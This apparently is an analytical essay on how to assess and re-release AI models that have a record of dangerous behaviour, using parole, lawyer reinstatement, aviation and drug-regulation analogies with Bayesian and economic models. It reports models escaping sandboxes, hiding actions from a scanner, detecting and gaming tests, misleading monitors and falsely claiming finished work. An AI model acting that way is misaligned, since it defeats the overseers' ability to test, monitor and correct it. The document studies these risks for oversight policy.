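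Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier figures, flawed models break out 40% of the time and sound ones 2%. A confirmed breakout therefore raises the chance of a flaw from 5% to 51%, and confirmation that the model stayed inside lowers it to about 3%. If damaged logs leave an even chance that the model broke out, the right estimate is about 27%. An assessor who ignored the unconfirmed incident would still use 5%.

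An unconfirmed breakout doesn't count as a record in the sense used here. It can justify more testing, but it would be unwise to impose a formal sanction based on rumors alone. In its guidance, the Board tells panels to consider how reliable the source of an allegation is, what information supports it, and how well it fits what else they know. The same checks make sense for an ambiguous log.

### Release under supervision

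Most prisoners the Board releases leave on licence, which means they must obey conditions and can be recalled to prison. Many also pass through an intermediate stage before release. The Board refused to release Sturnham at his first review in 2010 but recommended moving him to an open prison, where security is much lower. It approved his release a little over a year later.

The Parole Board's *Annex I Policy on Open Conditions* calls open conditions "the only true testing ground" because prisoners in a closed prison can't show that they can manage in conditions like those outside. Testing a model in a locked-down sandbox has the same problem. Anthropic's 24-hour review missed behavior that showed up only in wider use, and OpenAI now releases its models in stages. Parole is good support for this kind of gradual return, in which each stage provides evidence for the next.

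Supervision can also end. Under the Parole Board's *IPP Licence Termination Referrals Practice Update* (2025), the Board is presumed to end the licence of a person serving the abolished indefinite sentence after a qualifying period in the community. The Board doesn't apply its release test when someone already released seeks to end supervision. The *IPP Licence Termination Practice Advice Note* (2026) gives the period as two years from first release, and adds that panels can now release some recalled prisoners without conditions. A rule for AI models would need some equivalent, or a developer would have to monitor a repaired model more heavily than others indefinitely, whatever its later conduct.

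Conditional release depends on the power to reverse it. The police can find a parolee and return them to prison, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But a company can't recall a model whose weights it has published, because anyone may have a copy. Publishing the weights is therefore not like granting parole, and all the evidence has to come before release.

### How the risk falls over time

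Criminologists have measured how quickly a criminal record loses its predictive value. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009), Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura followed about 88,000 people whose first arrest in New York State was in 1980. They wanted to know how long someone had to go without another arrest before their risk of arrest fell to that of the general population of the same age.

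For people first arrested at 18, the answer was 7.7 years if the arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years for aggravated assault and 3.8 years for burglary. For robbery, it fell from 8.5 years for people first arrested at 16 to 4.4 years for those first arrested at 20.

The result also depends on the comparison group. The general population includes many people who have been arrested. When people with a record were compared with people who had never been arrested, the difference in risk shrank over time but did not disappear, so Blumstein and Nakamura suggested that employers decide how small a difference they could accept. An assessor of AI models can likewise compare a repaired model with the average model in use, which is a much easier test to pass, or with a model that has no known violation.

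These figures describe people after a first arrest, many of whom never went to prison, so they are a poor guide to the risk posed by a murderer who has served 20 years in prison. They do support the claim that clean conduct is evidence of lower risk and that a record should count for less as clean conduct accumulates.

The decline probably has two causes. People change as they get older, and those who have not changed tend to get arrested again, which removes them from the group with no new arrests. The second process can produce a steep decline by itself. Suppose half of a group has a 30% chance of arrest each year, the other half has a 3% chance, and nobody ever changes. The average risk in the first year is 16.5%. Among those who go seven years without an arrest, it is 5.5%, because only about one in eleven of them belongs to the high-risk half.

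A model with fixed weights does not change with age, so only this sorting can help its case. An assessor would learn nothing from a year the model spent in storage. The evidence comes from how many real opportunities for dangerous behavior the model has passed up, and a developer can supply thousands of those in a day. As in the worked example, however, sorting can't remove flawed models that detect every test.

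### What a disbarred lawyer has to show

Lawyers who lose their licenses for misconduct can usually apply to get them back. The clearest statement of what they need for reinstatement is in the Supreme Court of California's *Tardiff v. State Bar* (1980). David Tardiff had forged his clients' names on settlement payments and kept the money, and the court disbarred him in 1971. He applied for reinstatement in 1978, and by the hearings the next year he had repaid all his victims, one of them only a week earlier. Eight witnesses, five of them lawyers, spoke for him, and a psychiatrist who had treated him thought the chance that he would do it again was "almost nonexistent". The State Bar's court recommended reinstating him with two years of probation.

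The court refused, repeating a rule also found in the much older *Kepler v. State Bar* that someone seeking reinstatement must offer stronger proof of honesty than a first-time applicant whose character nobody has questioned. The Supreme Court of California was still applying the rule in 1986.

*Tardiff* requires a disbarred lawyer to offer stronger proof of good character than a first-time applicant, which is the closest match in established law to the proposal for AI models. The court explained that the new proof must be strong enough to overcome its own earlier judgment against the applicant's character. This seems to be a demand for more evidence, since nothing in the explanation requires a reinstated lawyer to be more honest than a new one. *Tardiff* also quotes an earlier ruling that nobody could promise never to offend again, and that the court could ask only for rehabilitation and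 present moral fitness.

Tardiff lost because his misconduct had continued after his disbarment. In 1972 he wrote more than 20 checks that he knew would probably bounce. The next year he borrowed $4,000 from a client of his employer, promising to repay it within 60 days when he knew he couldn't. He also appeared in court for his wife that year as though he still had a license. The misconduct stopped in 1974. Two justices would have reinstated him because they thought six years of reasonable conduct should have been enough.

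No rule told the court whether six years was enough. In an earlier case, *Roth v. State Bar*, the Supreme Court of California turned down another lawyer, and a dissenting justice complained that the court wanted "overwhelming" proof of reform and that he could not tell what would satisfy it. O'Brien and colleagues' "extremely high bar" for returning a dangerous model to use has the same weakness. A decision-maker could use a standard with no stated criteria to keep a model out of use forever, or to let it back after a token effort.

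The American Bar Association's model rule on reinstatement, which states can adopt or adapt, is more specific. A disbarred lawyer must wait at least five years before applying. The lawyer must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt", that they meet requirements that include obeying earlier disciplinary orders, recognizing that the misconduct was wrong and serious, committing no further professional misconduct, and having the honesty and current legal knowledge to practice. A lawyer who doesn't meet a requirement can still be reinstated by giving a good reason. The court can also attach conditions to the lawyer's return. A published list like this would be fairly easy to adapt for AI by replacing recognition of wrongdoing with an explanation of what caused the dangerous behavior. Before starting a repair, a developer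 could then know what it would have to show.

In *Tardiff*, the State Bar wanted the court to discount the favorable witnesses because none of them had seen Tardiff handle clients' money since his disbarment. The court pointed out that nobody could have, since he wasn't allowed to. The same problem arises with models, because barring a model from a task removes the best evidence of whether the bar is still needed. Developers can address this more easily than licensing courts can, because they can test the model in a convincing imitation of the forbidden situation or let a few employees use it under a monitor.

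### Protection instead of punishment

Courts often say that disbarment is meant to protect the public, not to punish the lawyer. In *Ex parte Wall* (1883), the US Supreme Court said its purpose was to keep unfit people from practicing in the courts. The Supreme Court of California has set the length of a lawyer's suspension by asking what "protection of the public requires". The Parole Board's work has a similar basis. In *Pearce*, the UK Supreme Court noted that the Board imposes no punishment when it makes findings about a prisoner's conduct.

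Treating disbarment as protection for the public rather than as punishment affects what a lawyer has to do to return. Someone who has served a punishment can expect it to end, but a disbarred lawyer who has waited five years has only earned the right to apply, because the wait alone doesn't show that clients would be safe. Once there is good enough evidence that they would be, the same reasoning supports reinstatement, since continued exclusion would no longer protect anyone.

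If the same is true of AI models, a fixed suspension makes little sense. Taking a model offline for six months and bringing it back unchanged would protect users only during those six months. OpenAI's quarantine of the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion is easier to defend as protection, but the company gave no terms for ending it, and a protective measure should have them.

The courts' description is incomplete. In *In re Ruffalo* (1968), the US Supreme Court acknowledged that disbarment is also a penalty for the lawyer, who was therefore entitled to fair notice of the charges. Losing a career harms the lawyer whatever the court intended. Similarly, withdrawing a model costs its developer money, so a rule meant purely for protection will still affect how developers behave.

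### An aircraft that went back into service

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020.

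To fly again, each plane needed new software that compared readings from two sensors and limited how far the program could override the pilots. Airlines also had to change some wiring, test the sensors, make a check flight and give pilots new training. Boeing had to show that the redesigned plane met the FAA's certification rules for airliners, not a stricter standard for aircraft with a fatal record, but the agency examined the proof much more closely than it had the first time. The FAA also took over from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. Boeing got part of that role back in September 2025.

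This supports demanding more evidence and changing who checks it. It also shows the value of knowing the cause. Investigators could trace the crashes to particular design decisions, and engineers could work out what the revised program would do with a given pair of sensor readings. Nobody can yet read a neural network's weights in this way. A developer who has retrained a model to stop it from breaking out of sandboxes usually knows only that the behavior became rarer in tests, which is a much weaker basis for confidence. Unlike an airliner, a model may also behave better because it is being tested.

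In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing. The fault was unrelated to MCAS. The repair had addressed the cause of the crashes but not weaknesses in how Boeing built its planes. As with Astra, the assessment depends largely on whether the assessor describes the original failure narrowly or broadly.

### Drug companies that submitted false data

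The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted its Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after a scandal in which generic drug makers bribed officials and faked test results. If the agency finds that an applicant has made untrue statements or committed similar acts that call its data into question, it can stop the scientific review of the company's pending applications and check whether their data are reliable. A company that wants the review to resume is expected to cooperate with the investigation, identify the people involved and remove them from positions of influence over the data, hire an outside auditor, and commit to a plan to prevent a recurrence.

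The agency holds the drugs to the usual requirements for safety and effectiveness, but it trusts the evidence less. In the terms of the worked example, a favorable result from a company known to have faked results has a likelihood ratio close to one, since the company might have reported it whether or not the drug worked. Collecting more results from the same source would be pointless until someone had checked the source.

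The FDA can also limit the policy to the part of a company where the problem lies. When it applied the policy to the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy in 2009, it targeted applications that relied on data from one factory. This is much the same principle as suspecting whatever shares the cause of a violation.

The policy best supports outside checks on an AI developer that has misreported its tests. Most of the violations described so far did not involve such misreporting. Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions itself, and a developer can report honestly on a dishonest model. But a model can also make the data unreliable, as when Anthropic's monitors accepted what Claude Mythos 5 had written about its environment. When a model has a record of misleading people, an assessor should treat its reports and written reasoning roughly as the FDA treats data from a suspect laboratory, and look for evidence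 that the model did not help produce.

### Differences between people and models

Lawrence's good conduct was persuasive partly because she had kept it up for more than 20 years. A prisoner can pretend to have reformed, but pretending every day for two decades in front of guards, psychologists and other prisoners is extremely hard. A flawed model only has to behave well while it is being tested, and it doesn't get tired. It may also face the same few kinds of test each time.

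Her record also described the same person throughout. A developer can retrain a model overnight, and the clean results from before the change then describe a slightly different system. Retraining can improve a model faster than any prisoner can improve, but a later update meant only to make the model more persistent could undo that improvement. An assessor would need a way to decide which updates require another look, which depends partly on what the record attaches to.

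Copying makes a model easier to test, but it also multiplies the harm the model can do after release. Developers can run a model 10,000 times in situations that tempt it to misbehave. If those runs are realistic and independent, and the model never misbehaves, then a true misconduct rate of 3 in 10,000 or more is unlikely, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of getting through every run without misbehaving. Parole boards will never have comparable evidence about a person. But a model that handles a million such situations a day and misbehaves in 3 out of every 10,000 will do so 300 times daily, whereas a parole board that makes a mistake releases one dangerous person. This is a reason to require very low rates of misconduct from every widely used model, whether or not it has a record.

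Researchers can also do things to a model that would be impossible or cruel with a person, such as resampling it from the moment before its violation. A parole board would learn a great deal by putting Lawrence back in the dentist's office in 1971 with her present frame of mind, but it has to rely on interviews and prison files. In principle, the evidence about a model could therefore be much better than any available in parole, though the model may be able to tell a reconstruction from the real situation.

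People also have a claim to be released that models are not usually thought to have. *Lawrence* rests partly on a constitutional interest in liberty, which is why a governor can't keep someone in prison on a hunch. English courts have said that the longer a prisoner has stayed beyond the minimum term, the more anxiously the Parole Board should examine whether the risk is unacceptable. Disbarred lawyers have a livelihood at stake, and California's court has said that the law favors those who reform. These claims don't always lead to leniency. Counsel's *R (on the application of King) v Parole Board*, a report in a legal magazine, describes a ruling that the Board may not weigh the risk posed by recalled fixed-term prisoners against the benefits of releasing them.

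Withdrawing an AI model does not keep anyone in prison, as denying parole does. The developer loses revenue and users lose a useful tool. These losses matter, but the developer can often offer users another model. Decision-makers can therefore be more cautious with models than with prisoners. This reasoning also permits more caution about models without a record, so it does not by itself justify treating models with a record differently.

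The comparison with lawyers is further complicated because the ordinary standard for lawyers is already high. A first-time applicant to the bar normally has to finish law school, pass an examination and satisfy the authorities of their good character, so "stronger proof than at first admission" is a demanding requirement. New AI models face no such settled standard. Their developers mostly choose the tests and decide what counts as passing, so a rule requiring somewhat stronger proof for a model with a record could still require less than a careful regulator would want for any model.

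## Whether a record justifies a higher bar

A careful regulator should base the amount of proof it requires for any model on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A record of dangerous behavior justifies a stricter acceptance threshold if it changes how bad those mistakes would be, but not just because it makes a flaw more likely.

### The threshold as a balance of costs

Suppose that withholding a sound model costs B, the benefit its users lose, and that releasing a flawed one costs H, the harm it does minus any good. If the model has probability p of being flawed, releasing it costs p × H on average and withholding it costs (1 − p) × B. Release is the cheaper choice when

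p < B / (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 99, this gives 1%, the threshold in the worked example.

In *Burden of Proof*, the law professor Kaplow (2012) reasons in much the same way about decisions on what people may do in future, such as whether to license a driver. He argues that an examiner needs a different degree of confidence to grant an ordinary license than to grant one for carrying hazardous substances. Civil courts mostly ignore such differences and ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. That would be the right test if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, since the formula then gives 50%. Kaplow also points out that high stakes alone don't justify a strict threshold. A model that is twice as useful and twice as dangerous as another has the same 1% threshold.

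A violation raises p but doesn't change B or H unless it shows that the model could do more harm than the assessor had thought. If H doubles to 198, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

A record can raise H even if it reveals no new ability. Suppose a monitor would stop 90% of the harm from a flawed model, so that H is 9.9 and the threshold is 9.2%. If the model has a record of disguising its actions from a scanner, as OpenAI's long-horizon model did, the assessor may expect the monitor to stop only 50% of the harm. That raises H to 49.5 and lowers the threshold to 2%.

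A violation can also indicate what sort of flaw a model has. Suppose half of all flawed models misbehave often and would do 180 units of harm, while the rest misbehave rarely and would do 18, for an average of 99. If the first kind is nine times as likely to break out in testing, a flawed model that has broken out is 90% likely to be of that kind. The average harm rises to about 164 units, and the threshold falls to 0.6%. Later clean results raise the threshold again, because models that misbehave often are less likely to produce them.

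### One threshold for every model

On the uniform-standard view, the assessor applies the same formula to every model and treats a model's record as one piece of evidence about the formula's inputs. Two models that would do the same good and harm face the same threshold, whatever their records. Nobody seems to have defended this view in print for AI models, but English law on protecting children has a similar structure.

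The UK Supreme Court's *S-B (Children)* (2009) concerned a baby whom one of his parents had injured. The court held that a grave allegation doesn't need stronger proof than any other, so "more likely than not" is enough to establish what happened. For predictions, the required likelihood depends on the harm to be prevented, as it does in the formula. The court explained that a smaller likelihood justifies immediate action if the fear is that a child will be killed than if it is that the child will miss school.

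It can take strong evidence to prove that an inherently improbable event happened. In *Re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann explained, in an opinion the court followed, that some judges had confused this with a higher standard of proof. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI models. A developer who must supply three clean test batteries when a competitor needs only one seems to face a higher bar, but both must get below the same 1% threshold. The judges in *Re B* also saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability". Likewise, a frightening violation can be weak evidence of a flaw if many sound models would have done the same thing in that test.

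### Counting the same record twice

An assessor who trusts a model less because of its record, and then also tightens the threshold because of that record, counts the record twice. In the worked example, evidence has to divide the clean model's odds of a flaw by about 5 to bring the probability from 5% down to 1%. After a breakout, it has to divide the odds by about 104, which is 20 times as much, because the assessor estimated that flawed models are 20 times as likely to break out as sound ones. If the assessor also tightens the threshold to 0.1%, evidence has to divide the odds by about 1,050. Under the original threshold, that much evidence would be needed only if flawed models were about 200 times as likely to break out.

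Counting the record twice also leads to worse decisions. Suppose testing brings the probability that this model is flawed down to 0.5%. The expected loss would be 0.495 from releasing it and 0.995 from withholding it. An assessor using the stricter threshold would still withhold it, accepting about twice the expected loss.

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about criminal trials. Laudan (2018), in *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, proposes that juries should convict serial offenders on weaker proof than first-time offenders. He estimates that a guilty serial offender who goes free commits 1.2 more serious crimes within about three years, compared with 0.4 for a first-time offender. He puts the harm of convicting an innocent person at 2.2 in both cases, including the crimes the real culprit goes on to commit. A formula like the one above then puts the threshold for conviction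 at 65% for serial offenders and 85% for everyone else.

Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, replies that the record would also raise the jury's estimate of guilt. If jurors think guilt is 70% likely based on the record alone, and the standard is also about 70%, they can convict when the rest of the evidence favors neither side. If their estimate based on the record is higher, they can convict even when the other evidence points toward innocence.

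Findley (2018), in *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System*, adds that a record already hurts defendants under the current standard. Defendants with no prior conviction are about twice as likely to be acquitted. He also reports that about 44% of exonerated people have a record, compared with about a third of the general population. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right comparison is with people who get arrested, and more than 60% of those in a study that Laudan cites had prior convictions.

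One defense of Laudan's proposal doesn't carry over to AI models. In a trial, the record bears on two separate questions, whether the defendant committed the crime and what the defendant will do if acquitted, so a jury could use it for both. The assessor of a model is asking only about the future. Once the assessor has used the record to estimate how likely a flaw is and how much harm it would do, the record has no further bearing on how dangerous the model is, so a stricter threshold would need some other justification.

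### Deterring careless releases

A developer who expects a stricter threshold for models with a record has more reason to be careful before the first release. Kaplow accounts for this kind of deterrence in what he calls mixed cases. For example, taking away a drunk driver's license keeps that driver off the road, and the prospect of losing a license discourages others from driving drunk. The best threshold depends on both effects and on how much harmless activity people give up for fear of a mistaken ban.

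The deterrent effect wouldn't have to be large for the stricter threshold to break even. Withholding the model with a 0.5% chance of a flaw led to an expected loss 0.5 higher than releasing it would have, and a flawed release leads to a loss of 99. Preventing one flawed release for about every 200 such models withheld would be enough.

If the aim of a higher bar is to deter developers, a fine could do that without depriving users of a model that is probably sound. A regulator can also set a fine according to how careless the developer was, whereas a higher bar penalizes developers according to how much the model is worth to them. Developers could also avoid a record by testing less, which might cancel the benefit of the higher bar.

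### Public confidence

People may react more angrily when a developer brings back a model with a record and it misbehaves again than when a new model misbehaves for the first time. If they also abandon sound models, the repeated failure does more damage. Suppose the lost trust adds another 99 to H, bringing it to 198. The threshold then falls to 0.5%. This doesn't count the record twice, because the added harm comes from the public's reaction and not from a higher chance of a flaw.

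The harm from lost trust is very hard to estimate, so a regulator could justify almost any threshold by choosing a large enough estimate. A stricter threshold for models with a record of dangerous behavior might also give people false confidence in models that have no such record but that nobody has examined closely.

Regulators can also reassure the public without raising the burden of proof. An outside assessor could examine a model with a record of dangerous behavior more closely but hold it to the same threshold, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

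### Errors in the assessor's estimate

A stricter threshold makes sense as a margin for error when an assessor's errors tend to make models look safer than they are. The margin should be larger for models whose estimates are more sensitive to such errors. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a margin. If the assessor thinks the true chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%, the average is 0.5%, and the expected loss is the same as if the assessor were sure of 0.5%.

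The estimated chance of a flaw is often more sensitive to errors in the assumed pass rate for models with a record, because clearing them takes more test results. Suppose the assessor believes a flawed model passes each battery with probability 0.1, but the true probability is 0.2. After one battery, the clean model's chance of a flaw is 1.04% instead of the calculated 0.52%. After three, the chance for the model with a record is 0.84% instead of 0.1%. The same mistake makes the first estimate too low by a factor of two and the second by a factor of eight. To keep the true chance below 1% despite this mistake, the assessor would have to require a calculated chance of about 0.5% for the clean model and 0.13% for the one with a record.

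This is a good reason to require a lower calculated figure after a violation. But the margin depends on how much the estimate relies on the tests, so a model with no violations that started out under heavy suspicion would also need a wider margin. If the assessor has already reduced their confidence in the tests because of the violation, adding a margin for the same doubt counts it twice.

### A rule that is hard to argue away

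*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as they do with a numerical speed limit. A requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a "standard", because a court decides what it means after someone has driven. A rule leaves less to argue about, but it will also forbid some harmless conduct and permit some that is harmful.

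A case-by-case estimate gives a developer under commercial pressure plenty to dispute. The model that broke out in the worked example needed three clean batteries. If its developer persuades the assessor that the prior should be 1% instead of 5%, and that flawed models are only 4 times as likely to break out as sound ones, instead of 20, one battery is enough. Both arguments could be honest, since nobody has measured either number. OpenAI's September training pause had a similar weakness, because the company announced its conditions for resuming only a few days before it resumed.

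Tightening the threshold doesn't solve this problem. With the developer's preferred numbers, the model could meet even a threshold of 0.1% after two batteries, fewer than it originally needed to reach 1%. A rule that is hard to argue away would have to specify the evidence required. For any model that has left its test environment, it might require the model to pass four batteries designed by outsiders and the developer to explain why it left. Such a rule would sometimes be too harsh, such as when a model had misunderstood confusing instructions. It would also have little force if the developer could rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it rolled back its commitment to pause training.

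American law has a rule of this kind for people acquitted of a crime because of insanity. In *Jones v. United States* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the District of Columbia's system for confining them. As the opinion describes it, the government needed clear and convincing proof to commit anyone else to a hospital, but those acquitted had to prove that they were probably no longer ill or no longer dangerous to be released. Kaplow says some people loosely equate "clear and convincing" with a 75% probability. On that reading, a mentally ill person with a 60% chance of being dangerous would stay in the hospital after such an acquittal but could not be committed without one.

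The court in *Jones* reasoned that the verdict had established a criminal act caused by mental illness, and that lawmakers could reasonably infer continuing danger from it. They could therefore presume danger in all such cases instead of making the government prove it in each one. *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) repeats that the person is still entitled to release after recovering or ceasing to be dangerous. Like the English parole cases, *Jones* supports shifting the burden of proof after a proven violation better than it supports a stricter threshold, because the high standard for everyone else exists to protect their liberty.

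### Where the two views disagree

A uniform threshold of 1% and a rule that tightens it to 0.1% for any model with a record give different answers only when a model has a record and its final estimate falls between those figures. In one example, developers have made their tests harder to recognize, so a flawed model has only a 1% chance of recognizing every battery. Given the earlier figures for repairs and shared training, repeated testing can then lower each model's chance of a flaw to roughly the level shown here, but no further.

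| Model | Lowest reachable chance of a flaw | Uniform threshold | Stricter threshold for a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending model, not repaired | 1.04% | withhold | withhold |
| Repaired copy | 0.18% | release | withhold |
| New model from the same pipeline | 0.37% | release | release |
| Unrelated clean model | 0.05% | release | release |

The disagreement is about the repaired copy, which no number of clean test batteries can clear under the stricter rule. Its developer would have to find another kind of evidence or abandon the copy. Yet the rule allows the release of the new model, which is twice as likely to be flawed. A supporter of the rule could fix this by extending the record to every model that shares the likely cause of the violation. But the estimates already account for that cause, so the extension would count it twice for the new model too.

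The two views can also rank a pair of models in opposite orders. Suppose a clean model and a model with a record each have a 0.8% chance of being flawed, but a flaw in the clean model would do twice as much harm. Under the uniform view, the threshold is 0.5% for the clean model and 1% for the other, so the clean model is withheld and the one with a record is released. A rule based only on their records would release the clean model and withhold the other.

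## The objection that the rule punishes thorough testing

A model gets a record only if somebody finds out what it did, and its developer is usually best placed to look. A rule that makes a record expensive therefore gives developers a reason to train models that behave better, but also a reason to look less closely at the models they have.

### Two developers with the same flaw

Suppose two companies train equally capable models that both tend to break out of their test environment when a task gets hard. The thorough company spends months on tests designed to provoke this behavior, reads the logs, and catches its model breaking out. It pauses the model, retrains it, and then has to meet the stricter standard. The careless company runs a short set of routine tests, sees nothing wrong, and releases its model under the ordinary standard.

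The careless company's model is the more dangerous of the two, since nobody has tried to repair it or knows what to watch for, but the rule holds back the thorough company's model. That company has paid for the tests, lost time, and probably received some bad press, while its competitor signs up the customers. Next time, the thorough company may well run the short set of tests.

Something similar can happen with a company's whole history. Anthropic's first scan of its logs missed the January 2026 incident. If the company had stopped looking then, its record would include one fewer incident, but its models would be no safer.

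This objection combines two complaints. The first is that the rule treats not knowing whether a model is dangerous as evidence that it is safe. The second is that the rule gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly. The first complaint has a fairly good answer, but that answer doesn't resolve the second.

### How much a clean result is worth

A developer's detection effort is how likely its testing is to find a flaw that is there. Suppose that 20% of new models are flawed and that sound models always pass. The thorough company's tests catch 90% of flaws and the careless company's catch 10%. If each company trained 1,000 such models, the results would look like this:

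| | Thorough company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models caught | 180 | 20 |
| Flawed models that pass | 20 | 180 |
| Sound models that pass | 800 | 800 |
| Chance that a model that passed is flawed | 2.4% | 18.4% |

The careless company's clean result barely lowers the estimate from its starting point of 20%, so an assessor who applies Bayes' rule correctly will give that company almost no credit for it. To get below the 1% threshold from the earlier examples, a model would have to pass two rounds of the thorough company's tests or 31 rounds of the careless company's, even if each round had an independent chance of catching the flaw.

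After it finds a flaw, the thorough company also does better than the objection implies. Sound models always pass the tests, so a model that fails is flawed. If a repair has a 70% chance of working, the chance of a flaw falls to 30%, and passing one more round of tests lowers it to 4.1%. That is still too high for release, but it is less than a quarter of the 18.4% for the careless company's model, which has a clean record. Judging the models only by their records would favor the careless company's, even though it is more likely to be flawed. A rule based on the probability of a flaw would require more evidence about both models, and much more about the careless company's.

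This answer works only if the assessor knows how hard each company looked for flaws. If the careless company claims that its tests catch 90% of flaws and the assessor believes it, the assessor will estimate a 2.4% chance of a flaw instead of the correct 18.4%. If the assessor can't tell the companies apart and assumes that half of all developers are thorough, every clean model gets the same estimate of 11.1%, which gives the careless company credit that the thorough one earned.

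Developers don't know their own detection effort very well either, because they can't count the flaws they missed. The problem is worse when a model recognizes tests. A company may then spend months on testing, have a detection effort closer to 10% than to 90%, and see no sign of it in the results.

### When finding a flaw costs more than missing it

Even if the assessor were perfectly informed, the incentive problem would remain. The assessor wants to know whether the model is flawed, but the developer also has to consider the consequences of finding out.

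Let D be the developer's cost if its own tests find a flaw, including the repair, the delay and the extra evidence it must then produce. Let L be its loss if a flaw it missed comes to light after release, and let h be the chance that this happens. Missing a flaw costs the developer h × L on average, and finding it costs D. Even if the tests themselves are free, testing pays only while

hL > D

Suppose an undetected flaw has a 30% chance of surfacing and would then cost the developer $500 million, so hL is $150 million. If D is $100 million, the developer saves $50 million by finding the flaw. If a stricter standard raises D to $200 million, finding the flaw costs the developer $50 million more than not knowing about it.

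The developer doesn't know before testing whether there is a flaw. With the thorough company's figures, testing finds one 18% of the time (90% of 20%). At the lower value of D, the tests are therefore worth up to $9 million to the developer. At the higher value, the developer would lose $9 million on average by testing, even if somebody else paid for the tests. The incentive to test also weakens before D reaches $150 million. At $140 million the tests are worth only $1.8 million, and a developer thinking only of its profits would skip any that cost more.

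A rule that requires more evidence without a stricter threshold still raises D, because extra test batteries take time and money. Tightening the threshold as well raises D further. In this example, the extra evidence might account for the first $100 million and the tighter threshold for the second. The objection therefore also applies to the uniform-standard view, but in a milder form.

The example so far has treated hL as fixed, but a violation in real use also gives the model a record, so the stricter standard would add to the developer's loss there too. Suppose a record costs an extra $100 million whether it comes from testing or real use. Finding the flaw then costs $200 million, and missing it costs 30% of $600 million, or $180 million. The developer is still better off not finding the flaw, but by only $20 million. More generally, the extra cost of a record discourages testing only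 in proportion to the chance that the flaw would otherwise stay hidden.

| Chance that an undetected flaw surfaces | Developer's gain from finding it, ordinary standard | Developer's gain from finding it, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | –$50 million | –$140 million |
| 30% | $50 million | –$20 million |
| 90% | $350 million | $340 million |

The rule would mostly discourage developers from looking for the faults that outsiders are least likely to find. A model that hacks another company is likely to get caught, because the victim has a strong reason to investigate, so the stricter standard hardly affects a developer's reasons to test for hacking. But a model that tells users it has finished work it never started may go unnoticed for much longer.

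A regulator could refuse to release any model that hasn't passed enough tests. A developer would then have to run that many tests even if it feared what they might find, but the rule would still discourage it from running more. Suppose a model has passed two rounds of tests, so its chance of a flaw is 0.25% and it qualifies for release. The developer gains nothing with the regulator if the model passes a third round, and loses D if it fails. The same is true of searching the logs after release.

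The damage could be large even if few developers respond this way. Suppose 100 thorough developers each have one new model and a 2% chance of releasing a flawed model, ignoring repaired models. If the stricter standard persuades one of them to stop testing, that developer's chance rises to 20%. The rule would have to prevent about 9% of the flawed releases by the other 99 to make up for it. This weakens the deterrence argument considerably, because that argument was based only on developers who respond to the threat of a record by taking more care.

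All of this assumes that a developer that finds a flaw has to bear the cost. It could also keep the finding to itself.

### Economic research on testing and disclosure

Economists have studied a similar problem with ordinary products whose makers can find out how dangerous they are. A duty to disclose bad news can leave everyone with less information. Assuming that testing is free, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, concluded that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When sellers may keep quiet, buyers tend to take silence as a bad sign, so a seller might as well test and publish the result if it is good. When the law forces sellers to publish whatever they know, silence means only that the seller doesn't know, so a seller can skip testing without raising the same suspicion.

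Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reached a less extreme conclusion in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* by letting the cost of testing vary between firms. In their model, firms acquire less information under mandatory than under voluntary disclosure, but some still test.

Suppose customers will pay $100 million for a model they know is sound and $40 million for one they know is flawed. As before, 20% of models are flawed, so customers will pay $88 million for an untested model. If developers must disclose what they find, a developer that tests can also expect $88 million (80% of $100 million plus 20% of $40 million), so it gains nothing by testing.

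Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and half of all developers test. Those with good results publish them, and those with bad results stay silent, so customers can't tell them from developers that never tested. Customers know that some of the silent developers' models have failed a test, so they will pay only $80 million for any of them. A developer that tests has an 80% chance of getting $100 million and a 20% chance of getting $80 million, for an expected $96 million, compared with $80 million if it doesn't test. Testing is worth the $16 million difference, partly because a bad result lowers the price less than before and partly because an untested model now sells for less.

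A stricter standard for models with a record makes mandatory disclosure look even worse to the developer. If the standard costs the developer of a flawed model another $20 million, a developer that tests and must disclose can expect only $84 million. Testing now loses it $4 million, not counting the cost of the tests.

In the fuller model, testing keeps some of its value under mandatory disclosure, because a firm that knows the risk can set a better price. But Polinsky and Shavell would usually expect that value to be too small, since the firm doesn't capture all the benefit. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the information is worth half as much to the firm as to society. A developer may therefore test too little even without a penalty for what it finds.

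Polinsky and Shavell find that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better, and they could find no simple condition that determines which is. The advantage of voluntary disclosure is that more firms test and more good news comes out. An assessor of AI models mostly needs the bad news, which counts against applying this result directly. But firms in their model decide how carefully to make the product before they learn its risk. The model therefore leaves out a benefit of testing, which is that an AI developer that finds a fault in private can still repair it.

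Skipping tests helps a developer only if someone will accept an untested model. Customers may buy an untested product at a discount, but a regulator with a 1% threshold who thinks 20% of new models are flawed would refuse it.

Strict standards may not always discourage testing. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) analyzed sellers who choose their own tests and found that raising the certification standard could improve the information that reaches the market. A higher standard for all models makes it harder to get by on weak evidence. But if the higher standard applies only to models with a record of dangerous behavior, a developer can avoid it by not looking for that behavior.

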